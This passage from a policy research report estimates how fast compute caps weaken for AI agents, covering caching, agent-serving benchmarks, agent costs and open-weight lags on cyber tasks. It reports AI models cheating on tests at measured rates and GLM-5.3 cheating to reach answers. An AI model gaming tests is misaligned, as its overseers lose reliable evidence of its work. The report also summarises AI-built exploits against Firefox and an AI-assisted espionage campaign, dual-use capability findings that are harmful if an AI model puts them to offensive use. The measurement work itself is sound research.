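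The developer seems to matter more than the price, however. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's top model, Fable 5.2, cheated at the same rate as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most work. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor, Opus 5, though some of that difference could be chance. Grok 4.7 cheated more than any of the four open-weight models. Training that rewards passing tests could produce such differences in models of any size.

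A researcher could separate the effect of price from that of the developer by comparing large and small models that one company released at about the same time, or a model with its own compressed version. Until someone does this, the safest course is to audit both models' passes in every comparison, count each cheat as a failure and include its compute in the total.

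## Count the compute of a whole agent run

Compute per success also depends on how much computation a single attempt takes, and for an agent, it is easy to misestimate this by a factor of 50 or more. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the scaffold sends it the whole history again, including the instructions, the earlier steps, and every file and error message that the tools have returned. The run's compute depends heavily on whether the computer processes that history from scratch each time.

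### Prefix caching

Suppose an agent takes 200 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens. Without any storage, the model processes 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the next and 200,000 on the last. For m turns that each add d tokens, the total is

tokens processed = d × m × (m + 1) ÷ 2

which comes to 20.1 million. With prefix caching, the computer keeps the KV cache from earlier turns and processes only the new tokens. The total is then d × m, or 0.2 million.

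| Turns | Tokens processed without caching | With caching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 3-fold |
| 20 | 210,000 | 20,000 | 10.5-fold |
| 200 | 20.1 million | 0.2 million | 100-fold |

Caching saves no compute on a question answered in one turn, and it saves a little in a short conversation. It has therefore cut the compute of agents far more than that of chat, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

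The token counts overstate the saving, because a new token still has to be compared with all the stored ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a formula for the arithmetic, which simplifies to

FLOP per token = 2 × N + a × L

where N is the number of active parameters, L the number of tokens already in the context and a a constant that depends on the model's design. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, this is about 64 billion + 2 million × L. At a context of 32,000 tokens, the comparisons take as much arithmetic as the parameters do. At 200,000 tokens, they take six times as much.

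By this formula, the 200-turn run needs about 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP without caching and 5.3 × 10^16 with it, a 75-fold saving. An H100 at full speed would take 66 minutes for the uncached run and 53 seconds for the cached one. The true saving is smaller, because Kimi needs about four times as much comparison arithmetic for a token it writes as for one it reads. If the model wrote half the new tokens, the saving would be about 35-fold.

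Unlike quantisation, prefix caching removes operations, so it weakens a cap on operations performed as well as one on rated capacity. This is a one-time effect. In a study that began before agents used caching and ended two years later, when they all did, caching would make agents' compute fall an extra 6- to 9-fold per year. In the third year, it would contribute almost nothing. A forecast of how fast a cap will weaken should either assume caching at both ends of the period or report its effect separately.

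The cache also works only if the start of the text stays exactly the same. If a scaffold puts the current time at the top of the prompt, the computer has to process the whole history again at every turn, so some agents may have yet to gain most of this saving.

### Why a stored history strains memory

For every token that a model writes, the chips have to read the keys and values of the entire history from memory, but they do comparatively little arithmetic with them. For each token of history, Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes at 8-bit precision and performs about 8 million operations per token written. Epoch AI's example rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second and perform about 3.6 × 10^17 8-bit operations a second. The reading therefore takes about 61 trillionths of a second for each stored token, and the arithmetic takes about 22 trillionths.

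The gap is wider in practice. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. (The 30% also reflects the time that chips spend passing data to one another.) At those speeds, reading from memory takes about six times as long as the arithmetic.

Processing a fresh prompt takes much more time for arithmetic than for memory traffic, because the chips fetch each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens at once. For 100 users who each send 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's formulas give about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and one millisecond of memory traffic.

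A stored history also takes up space, about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, so the rack could hold roughly 2,900 such histories in its fast memory alongside the model. If the operator deletes an agent's history to make room while the agent's tools run, the computer must process it all again at the next turn.

### AgentX

Until 2026, most tests of serving speed sent chips unrelated requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. These tests can't show the effect of caching because the requests have no shared history. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, released a test that can show this effect. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the test, which replays 393 sessions that the firm's staff had run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

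According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, software recorded the length and timing of each request, with the staff's consent. It then deleted the prompts and code and replaced them with coded blocks of 64 tokens, so that a passage repeated from an earlier request still matches. For the test, a program fills the blocks with invented text, rebuilds each session with its pauses for tool use, and runs many sessions at once. After a warm-up that fills the cache, the program measures the system for an hour, then repeats the process with a different number of simulated agents.

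The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and 44% of sessions launched subagents, helper agents that start with a fresh context. Over 95% of the input could in principle come from the cache, but actual systems came close to that limit only when they had enough memory and sent each request to the right chips.

| System and model | Share of input served from cache |
|---|---|
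| B300 server, 384 agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% from the chips' memory, 1% from ordinary memory |
| B200 server, 196 agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% from the chips' memory, nearly 20% from ordinary memory |
| GB200 chips, 32 agents, MiniMax M3, poor routing | 28.8%, against a possible 96% |

The poorly routed system had split its cache into four separate parts, and a session that was sent to the wrong part had to start again. The system recomputed 71% of its input instead of 4%, or 18 times as many tokens. Under a cap on operations, an operator with this problem would lose most of the benefit of caching until someone fixed the routing.

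AgentX's median request also shows how caching shifts the bottleneck from arithmetic toward memory. By Epoch AI's formulas and efficiency figures, Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack would need about 108 milliseconds of arithmetic for that request with no caching and about 12 with 95% of the input cached. Reading the stored history takes about 13 milliseconds in both cases, plus the request's share of the time spent reading parameters. Memory reads therefore go from taking much less time than the arithmetic to taking at least as much. Operators can partly reverse this shift with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this triples output speed when memory is the limit.

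The sessions come from one firm's staff, who may not use agents as other people do, and the sessions don't record whether the work succeeded. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that such tests measure the system that serves the model and don't grade the agent's work. AgentX keeps the model and the workload the same, so any improvement must come from the chips or the serving software. This makes it useful for measuring that part of the erosion rate.

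Software alone can change the results within weeks. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August 2026, when improvements to an open-source serving program put the B200 ahead. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 contributions to public serving software that targeted AgentX. Each lets existing chips do more agent work under a cap on rated capacity.

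### Agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis published a similar test two months earlier. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes its recordings of coding agents that used open-weight models to resolve issues in public software projects. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and requests average 27,000 input tokens, far fewer than in AgentX. Most of the recordings are secret so that chipmakers can't tune their systems to them.

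The test finds the largest number of agents a system can serve at a fixed standard of service. DeepSeek V4 Pro has three standards: 20 tokens a second per agent with a wait of at most ten seconds for the first token, 60 with at most five seconds, and 180 with at most three. The software doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the search to find the maximum. The main figure is that maximum divided by the measured power of the chips in megawatts.

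A regulator would need to measure agents per rated FLOP/s instead of agents per megawatt. Agents per megawatt can rise because chips use less energy for each operation, which doesn't weaken a cap in FLOP/s. Artificial Analysis also reports agents per chip, and dividing that by the chip's rated speed gives agents per rated FLOP/s. The slowest speed standard, 20 tokens a second, is probably the most relevant to a cap, since someone secretly running thousands of agents could accept that speed to run more of them.

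Total throughput is a worse guide. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the throughput figure includes cached input tokens. If the cache supplies 95% of the input, the system processes only one in 20 of the input tokens it reports. Dividing a cluster's FLOP/s by that throughput would greatly understate the computation each processed token needs.

Chipmakers also contributed to the results. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia, while Artificial Analysis describes a year of work with several kinds of company, including chipmakers, cloud providers and buyers. Nvidia submitted the settings for its newer B300 and GB300 systems. Artificial Analysis worked out its own settings for Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X, and warned that those two might have more room to improve. The first results showed a large gain from Nvidia's older generation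 of chips to its newer one, but some of that gain may come from better tuning of the newer chips.

Nvidia's own claims are larger still. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, writes for the company that its Vera Rubin system processes up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 system. The ratio depends on the speed that each user gets. It becomes very large at a speed that the older system can barely reach, because that system then serves very few agents. In AgentX, for example, Nvidia's chips beat AMD's more than 20-fold on the Qwen3.5 model at 90 tokens a second per user, although the two companies' chips are close on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

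Koparkar's figure is also per megawatt. If the new system's rated speed per megawatt were, hypothetically, three times the old one's, the gain per rated FLOP/s would be at most tenfold, and lower at the speeds most operators use.

### More agent work from the same rated speed

Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful for a regulator because it compares growth in agent work with growth in rated speed. In November 2026, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for inference by their memory and their communication with one another as well as their FLOP/s. The reason for the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is that inference can improve much more than FLOP/s figures suggest.

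In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with records of chip sales. Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its rated 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of rated speed therefore grew 1.8-fold.

A cap on rated FLOP/s would therefore have weakened 1.8-fold for agents in that year even if nobody had released a better model. If that rate continued, nothing else changed, and a regulator lowered Aguirre's cap just enough to offset the weakening, the cap would reach the limit of satellite detection after about four years.

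An operator can do better than the average, which includes old chips still in use. If no chips left service, the year's new chips added 1.6 units of rated speed and 3.6 units of agent capacity for each unit of either that existed before. The new chips therefore did about 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of rated speed as the old ones. A company that replaced its whole capped cluster with new chips would get that increase at once.

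Newer chips don't always do more work per rated FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI, a rack of GB300 chips has 50% more rated speed and 50% more memory than a rack of GB200 chips, but reads that memory no faster. A job limited only by memory speed would run equally fast on both, so it would do a third less work per rated FLOP/s on the newer rack. The extra memory can make up for this by holding more histories, as it did for the B300 in AgentX.

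How much of a cap each chip uses up also depends on the precision that the law specifies. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips run 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit, and the previous generation had no such mode. If a law rated every chip at its fastest precision, Blackwell chips would use up twice as much of the cap as they would if the law rated them at 8-bit. If all the new chips were of this kind, the gain from replacing old ones would then shrink from 2.25-fold to about 1.1-fold.

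It is less clear that agents gain more from new chips than chat does. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, with almost no difference between requests with 8,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. That seems to conflict with a large extra gain for agents, probably because the May model assumed that chips process every request's full input. It allowed for speculative decoding, and for overlapping the reading of one prompt with the writing of another answer, but not for prefix caching. Without caching, arithmetic takes most of the time on long requests, so faster memory helps them less. The two estimates also cover different sets of chips. To settle this, someone would have to apply the index to chat and agent work over the same year.

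### What sets the tokens per task

Better chips don't change the number of operations in a task, so an agent can get more done under a cap on operations only by processing fewer tokens or using a model that needs fewer operations per token. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, that agents consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Many of those tokens are presumably cached history, so the ratio of operations could differ considerably from 15. The numbers below come from applying the Kimi K2.6 formula to the 200-turn run, with caching and with every token treated as one that the model reads.

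| Change to the run | FLOP (× 10^16) | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 200 turns of 1,000 tokens | 5.3 | 1 |
| Twice as many turns | 18.6 | 3.5 times more |
| Half as many tokens per turn | 1.6 | 3.2 times less |
| A 5,000-token summary every 50 turns | 2.8 | 1.9 times less |

Longer tasks need disproportionately more compute. The run with 400 turns has twice as many tokens, and each token has, on average, twice as much history behind it. If the scaffold did nothing to limit the context, an agent's compute per hour of human work would rise with task length, even if the model never made mistakes.

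The same effect multiplies the gains from a better scaffold. Much of what an agent reads is tool output. When the agent searches a program for a function, a poor scaffold might return whole files, while a better one would return only the matching lines. If that halves the tokens per turn, it cuts the run's compute more than threefold. A chatbot answering a short question has no tool output to trim.

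Summarising the context is another way to keep the history short. The scaffold has the model condense its history, discards the original and continues from the summary. This breaks the cached prefix, but the computer only has to reprocess the summary, whose 5,000 tokens take little compute. In the example, summarising nearly halves the compute. However, the summary may leave out something the agent needs a hundred turns later. If summaries cut the success rate from 60% to 32%, they don't reduce the compute per success.

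Raising reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it acts, would use up much more of a cap on rated capacity than of a cap on operations. In the median AgentX request with 95% of the input cached, the model reads about 7,100 new tokens and writes 444. By Epoch AI's formula, the new input needs nearly five times as much arithmetic as the output. But the model fetches the whole history from memory for each token it writes, and that accounts for almost all of the request's reading of stored context. Doubling the amount of thinking would therefore add only about a sixth to the operations but double the memory traffic. Long tool outputs, by contrast, mostly use up a cap on operations.

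Thinking can also shorten a run. An agent that spends 2,000 extra tokens on a plan and avoids ten mistaken steps uses much less compute overall, because each mistaken step would have stayed in its history and added to the compute of later calls. Tokens per turn is therefore a poor measure of efficiency on its own. A researcher should log the uncached input, output, context length and model for every call, and use them to total the compute over the run.

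### Strong planners and cheap workers

Belcak and colleagues recommend having a large model direct small ones. This saves compute in a second way, because each small model has its own short context. The approach suits work that can be done section by section, such as on a large codebase or a network of 20 computers.

Suppose the 200 turns of the example are split into 20 separate jobs of ten turns each. For each job, the planner writes instructions and reads results, which adds 2,000 tokens to its context. The workers use a model that needs a twentieth of the operations.

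| Arrangement | FLOP (× 10^16) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One strong model does everything | 5.3 | none |
| Strong planner, strong workers | 1.9 | 2.8-fold |
| Strong planner, cheap workers | 0.49 | 11-fold |
| Strong planner, workers that cost nothing | 0.42 | 13-fold |

Part of the saving comes from keeping every context short, which would help even if all the workers were as strong as the planner. Using workers that need less compute per token cuts the total almost fourfold further. The planner then accounts for 85% of the operations, so further gains have to come from a planner that uses less compute per token or reads less.

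The saving also depends on how often workers make mistakes. If each worker had a 5% chance of spoiling the whole job without the planner noticing, 36% of runs would succeed, and each success would still take about a quarter of the compute used by a single strong model that never failed. At a 10% chance, only 12% of runs would succeed and the saving would almost disappear. Planners that can check workers' results will do much better. Someone using agents to look for weaknesses in many computers could often check the results, because a weakness either works or it doesn't. Jobs that need a consistent argument or a careful sequence of actions are harder to divide.

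Subagents also add load to the hardware because each one starts without a cached history. Launching several at once sends the chips a burst of new text to process. Quilici and colleagues saw this effect in long waits for the first token on a heavily loaded GB300 system.

Estimates of how many agents the world could run depend on the same choice of model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion agents, assuming they run on cheap models. To estimate how many dangerous agents a cap would allow, a regulator has to know what share of the agents' work needs a strong model. Nobody has published that share for dangerous tasks, and the share for ordinary coding might be quite different.

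### Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain on the cost of agents

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that agent work at the frontier is becoming more expensive despite these possible savings. He starts from METR's time horizons, which show that the longest tasks AI could do grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours over seven years. In the same period, he notes, the number of tokens that models generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the tasks grew about 3,600-fold, as from three seconds to three hours, then models came to generate nearly 30 times as many tokens for each hour of human work.

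Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that task in human time. He couldn't take this figure directly from METR, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and often spends far more than it needs to. Instead, he used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending, and marked two points on every curve. At the "sweet spot", the model does an hour of human work for the least money. At the "saturation point", a 10% rise in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

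The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human programmer. The hourly cost rises steeply past the sweet spot. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the start of the plateau, which Ord takes as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially.

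He acknowledges that the chart covers few models, that he compared costs with time horizons rather than release dates, and that METR's price estimates for the OpenAI models may be several times too high. Part of the high cost near a plateau may also come from long contexts and repeated attempts that a better scaffold than METR's would avoid.

Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, was more optimistic about inference costs in general. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of his reply, he was answering a related argument of Ord's. Ord had reasoned that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them think for longer, and that this burden would remain because users pay for the extra thinking every time, while a developer pays for training once. Denain cited a later model that matched an earlier one's score on FrontierMath eight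 months afterwards with nearly 90% fewer tokens. At that pace, the tokens needed for a fixed score would fall roughly 30-fold in a year.

Ord follows the best agent at each date, which attempts longer tasks every year, while Denain follows a fixed score, so both trends can hold at once. Suppose the best agent does a two-hour task for $240 this year, and next year the best agent does a six-hour task for $2,000 while the two-hour task costs $20 (all figures invented). The best agent's hourly cost has nearly tripled, from $120 to $333, but the cost of the same work has fallen 12-fold. The erosion rate is measured for a fixed result, so a regulator would need Denain's kind of measurement to see how fast a cap weakens.

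His example is limited evidence about agents, though. FrontierMath consists of separate maths problems, so the model doesn't have to keep a plan going through hundreds of dependent steps. He also counted tokens rather than compute, and a larger model that writes a tenth as many tokens might still use more than a tenth of the compute.

Ord's figures give some evidence of how fast the price of an agent run falls at a fixed task length. At its limit, o3 needed about $525 for a task of an hour and a half. GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months later, could do a two-hour task for about $240. At that rate, the price would fall about 12-fold in a year. This is too little evidence to establish a trend, because it covers only two models, the prices are estimates, and o3's figure comes from the flat end of its curve, where extra spending adds almost nothing.

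That flat end may be the most important part of Ord's chart for a regulator. The first agent to complete a task of a given length usually does so near the agent's saturation point, at a very high cost. A later agent with a longer horizon can do the same task near its sweet spot. For Grok 4, the hourly cost differs 32-fold between those two points. So even if the sweet-spot cost never fell, a task could become many times cheaper within a generation or two of its first completion. Agent costs would then fall steeply early on, as Roodman and Bye found for prices.

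Rising bills don't settle the question either way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That growth could come from longer tasks, more tasks, or more tokens per task, and only the last is relevant to agents' efficiency.

METR has since developed a measure that comes closer to what Ord asked for. The Decoder reports that it is based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Contestants have made 82 improvements since May 2024, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews, and separately with an AI model, that each 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six AI models work on the same problem.

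METR calls the human estimate very uncertain, but its design suits long tasks that have no single right answer. The result is a measured speed-up, so a researcher could divide an agent's total FLOP by the percentage gained and track that number from year to year. The total would have to include the compute spent on failed ideas, which took up most of the human contestants' time.

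## Find out which dangerous tasks need broad ability

The hypothesis depends on dangerous agents needing breadth, reliability and coherence together. Some probably do, but others could do serious harm with one well-practised skill, even if they failed hundreds of times. For those agents, a cap may weaken about as fast as it does for narrow tasks.

### What each kind of harm requires

How much a model's failures matter depends on whether the operator loses anything besides compute when an attempt fails, and whether the agent can tell that it failed. The table applies this to software attacks, automated AI research and long covert operations, using judgements rather than measurements.

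| Task | Breadth | Reliability | Coherence | What a failed attempt does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an attack on one widely used program | Low | Low | High | Wastes compute, and a test copy of the program reveals the failure |
| Breaking into a defended network | High | High | High | May alert the defenders |
| Improving a measurable part of AI training | Medium | Low | High | Wastes compute, and the score reveals the failure |
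| Choosing which AI research to pursue | High | High | Medium | May go unnoticed for months |
| Spying on an organisation for months | High | Very high | Very high | May end the operation |

The two software attacks differ in everything except coherence, and the two kinds of AI research differ almost as much. "Cyber" and "AI research" are therefore too broad for a regulator to assign each a single erosion rate.

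### Short cyber tasks and long attacks

Cyber is the best-measured of these areas. Most evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run, and report the lag, or the time since a closed model first did as well. Open-weight models are often cheaper, so they are a rough stand-in for what an operator with little compute could use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models on short and long cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The short tests were 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The long tests were "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to attack from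 start to finish. One has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by five months on the narrow tasks, but on the range it fell short of a mid-sized Anthropic model that was seven months older.

This supports the hypothesis more directly than a comparison across laboratories would. But the extra lag for GLM-5.2 amounts to a single Anthropic release, and AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If it lacked the skill, a developer could perhaps train that skill without making the model better at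 long tasks.

Retries matter because some models are much cheaper to run than others. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Counting only narrow tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 was 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. On the range, about 70 V4 Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if they get stuck in different places.

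The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a wider mix of tests. The scores in the table come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The last column shows the ratio of Mythos Preview's odds of success (the share it got right divided by the share it got wrong) to GLM-5.2's.

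| Test | Work | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science exam | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience | Hard science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug repair | 75.3 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 2.9 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 |

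The gap widens steadily from exams to extended work. Leaked questions could explain part of this, since the exams are public and PortBench is private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The odds ratios for ExploitBench and PortBench are rough because both benchmarks give partial credit.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, as Z.ai appears to do for its own customers. To check that this didn't hurt performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science exam and a maths exam. Matching those scores doesn't rule out a drop in performance on long agent runs, where compressed models have tended to get worse the most.

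### Can the cyber lag be compared with the general lag?

According to Epoch AI, open models lag closed ones by about four months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber. Both figures rely on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. To find a lag, a researcher takes an open model's score and looks up when a closed model first reached it. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by 18 November 2025, five months earlier.

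Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models since January 2026 had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index for cyber in October 2026. They found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

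These two figures don't show that cyber skills spread more slowly than general ones. The general lag is an average over several months, while the cyber lag describes one model. Closed models also improve in jumps. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks. If an open model falls just short of such a jump, its lag is measured from the last closed model before the jump, and that lag grows every month until another open model clears it. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a lag of six to seven months dates from about February, shortly before the jump. An open model that cleared the jump in August would have had a lag of about four months.

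CAISI's comparison is fairer because it judged both kinds of ability in one model at one time. It found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months in overall ability and about four in cyber ability, the reverse of Epoch AI's order. Long lags also occur without any agent work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

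### From a lag to attempts

The time an open model takes to catch up shows how soon anyone can download a model with a given ability, but not how much compute that ability takes. An open model that catches up after six months might use a fiftieth of the original's compute per success, or it might use more.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* allows a rough conversion because it measures the length of hacking task that each model can complete. The best closed models of early 2026 had a 50% time horizon of a little over three hours. The open-weight GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months, which is also how long the frontier's horizon has taken to double since 2024, so its horizon was about half as long. By the constant-error formula used earlier for METR's horizons, the closed models would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and GLM-5 on 64%. On eight-hour tasks, the rates would be 17% and 3%. GLM-5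 would therefore need 1.25 times as many attempts per success on the one-hour tasks and six times as many on the eight-hour tasks. If each of its attempts used a tenth of the compute, it would still use less compute per success on both.

The horizon depends on how much compute the evaluator allows. When the researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with 10 million tokens each, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. A study that gives every model the same small budget may understate what an operator could do with more tokens or more attempts.

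GLM-5.3 shows how quickly success can rise with no increase in compute per token. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about two months apart. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two models have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. If the two models have the same number of active parameters, each extra success that GLM-5.3 achieves with the same number of tokens lowers the compute per success.

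### Six versions of Firefox

In October 2026, Epoch AI measured the cost of a serious attack by having GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox web browser inside a sandbox, an isolated set-up with no connection to real users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of compute for each success. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute.

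The Firefox work was narrow in subject but long. An agent needs coherence to work on one problem for 12 to 48 hours, so a task can be both narrow and long-horizon. For such a task, a compute cap could weaken at either the faster or the slower rate. The work needed little reliability because failures happened offline.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project in total, including building the test environment and running preliminary experiments. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six successes. An attacker who reused the set-up for a hundred targets would bring the average down to about $2,000. The running cost is the better figure for measuring erosion, as long as the preparation stays the same from year to year.

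The model had no successes on Chrome, so compute per success is undefined. The result shows only that $100,000 was not enough for this model with these instructions. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, Firefox and Chrome are the same kind of program, and the difference in difficulty was enough to reduce six successes to none. A regulator who estimated the erosion rate from Firefox alone would learn little about harder targets.

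The result also helps show how low a cap would have to be. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1,000 pays for about ten of them for two days. A cluster of 100 H100s, the level at which *A Narrow Path* would start requiring a licence, could run about ten such attacks at once. No proposed cap would prevent an attack of this size, though a cap could limit how many run at once.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a similar experiment with a stronger model but a lower success rate than Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview built working attacks for 8 of 18 Firefox N-days (flaws that are already public). The results don't conflict, because Anthropic counted individual flaws and Epoch AI counted browser versions. An attacker who can choose among several flaws in a version needs only one to work. If the model succeeds on 44% of flaws and the outcomes are independent, four flaws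 are enough for a 90% chance of at least one success.

### Specialists and whole operations

With a specialised system, a cap would weaken as fast as it does for narrow tasks. An attacker doesn't need a model that can also write contracts or plan a marketing campaign, and a developer could distil the one relevant skill into a small model. Open models have caught up quickly in building attacks, which gives this argument some support. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities in building complete attacks unaided. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

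GLM-5.3, though, is a general model that also does ordinary coding, not a small specialist, and accounts differ on where its cyber skill came from. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically for cyber tasks, whereas Z.ai's own announcement called the cyber capabilities "emergent". If they came from training on general coding, the model's success is no evidence that a developer could train on cyber tasks alone. Testing the specialist argument properly would require training a small model for one kind of attack and comparing its compute per success with that of a large general model.

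The opposing argument is that difficult operations fail at steps outside the agent's specialty. An agent that builds an excellent attack still has to find the target, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Anthropic makes this point about its own experiment, but adds that scarce expertise has historically held up building the attack more than any other step. Other steps may be tedious but not difficult, and people can do them.

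Results on whole operations are weaker than those on single skills. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage scenarios, based partly on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failed approaches. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The lag for building attacks was four months, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind on whole operations, although three scenarios are few and the two companies used different tests.

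Irregular also studied how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorised in training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Sometimes it gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Memorised code can also help an attacker whose target runs popular software. But the model has not memorised a company's private code, so its success on open-source programs may overstate what it could do there.

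People can make up for an agent's lack of broad ability by doing the parts of a task it can't. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of operations. If people did the remaining 10% to 20%, a team of fixed size could handle five to ten times as many operations. An inference cap doesn't limit the people, but once they were fully occupied, extra compute wouldn't let them run more operations. It would then no longer matter how fast the cap weakened for the automated part, unless agents learned to do the rest.

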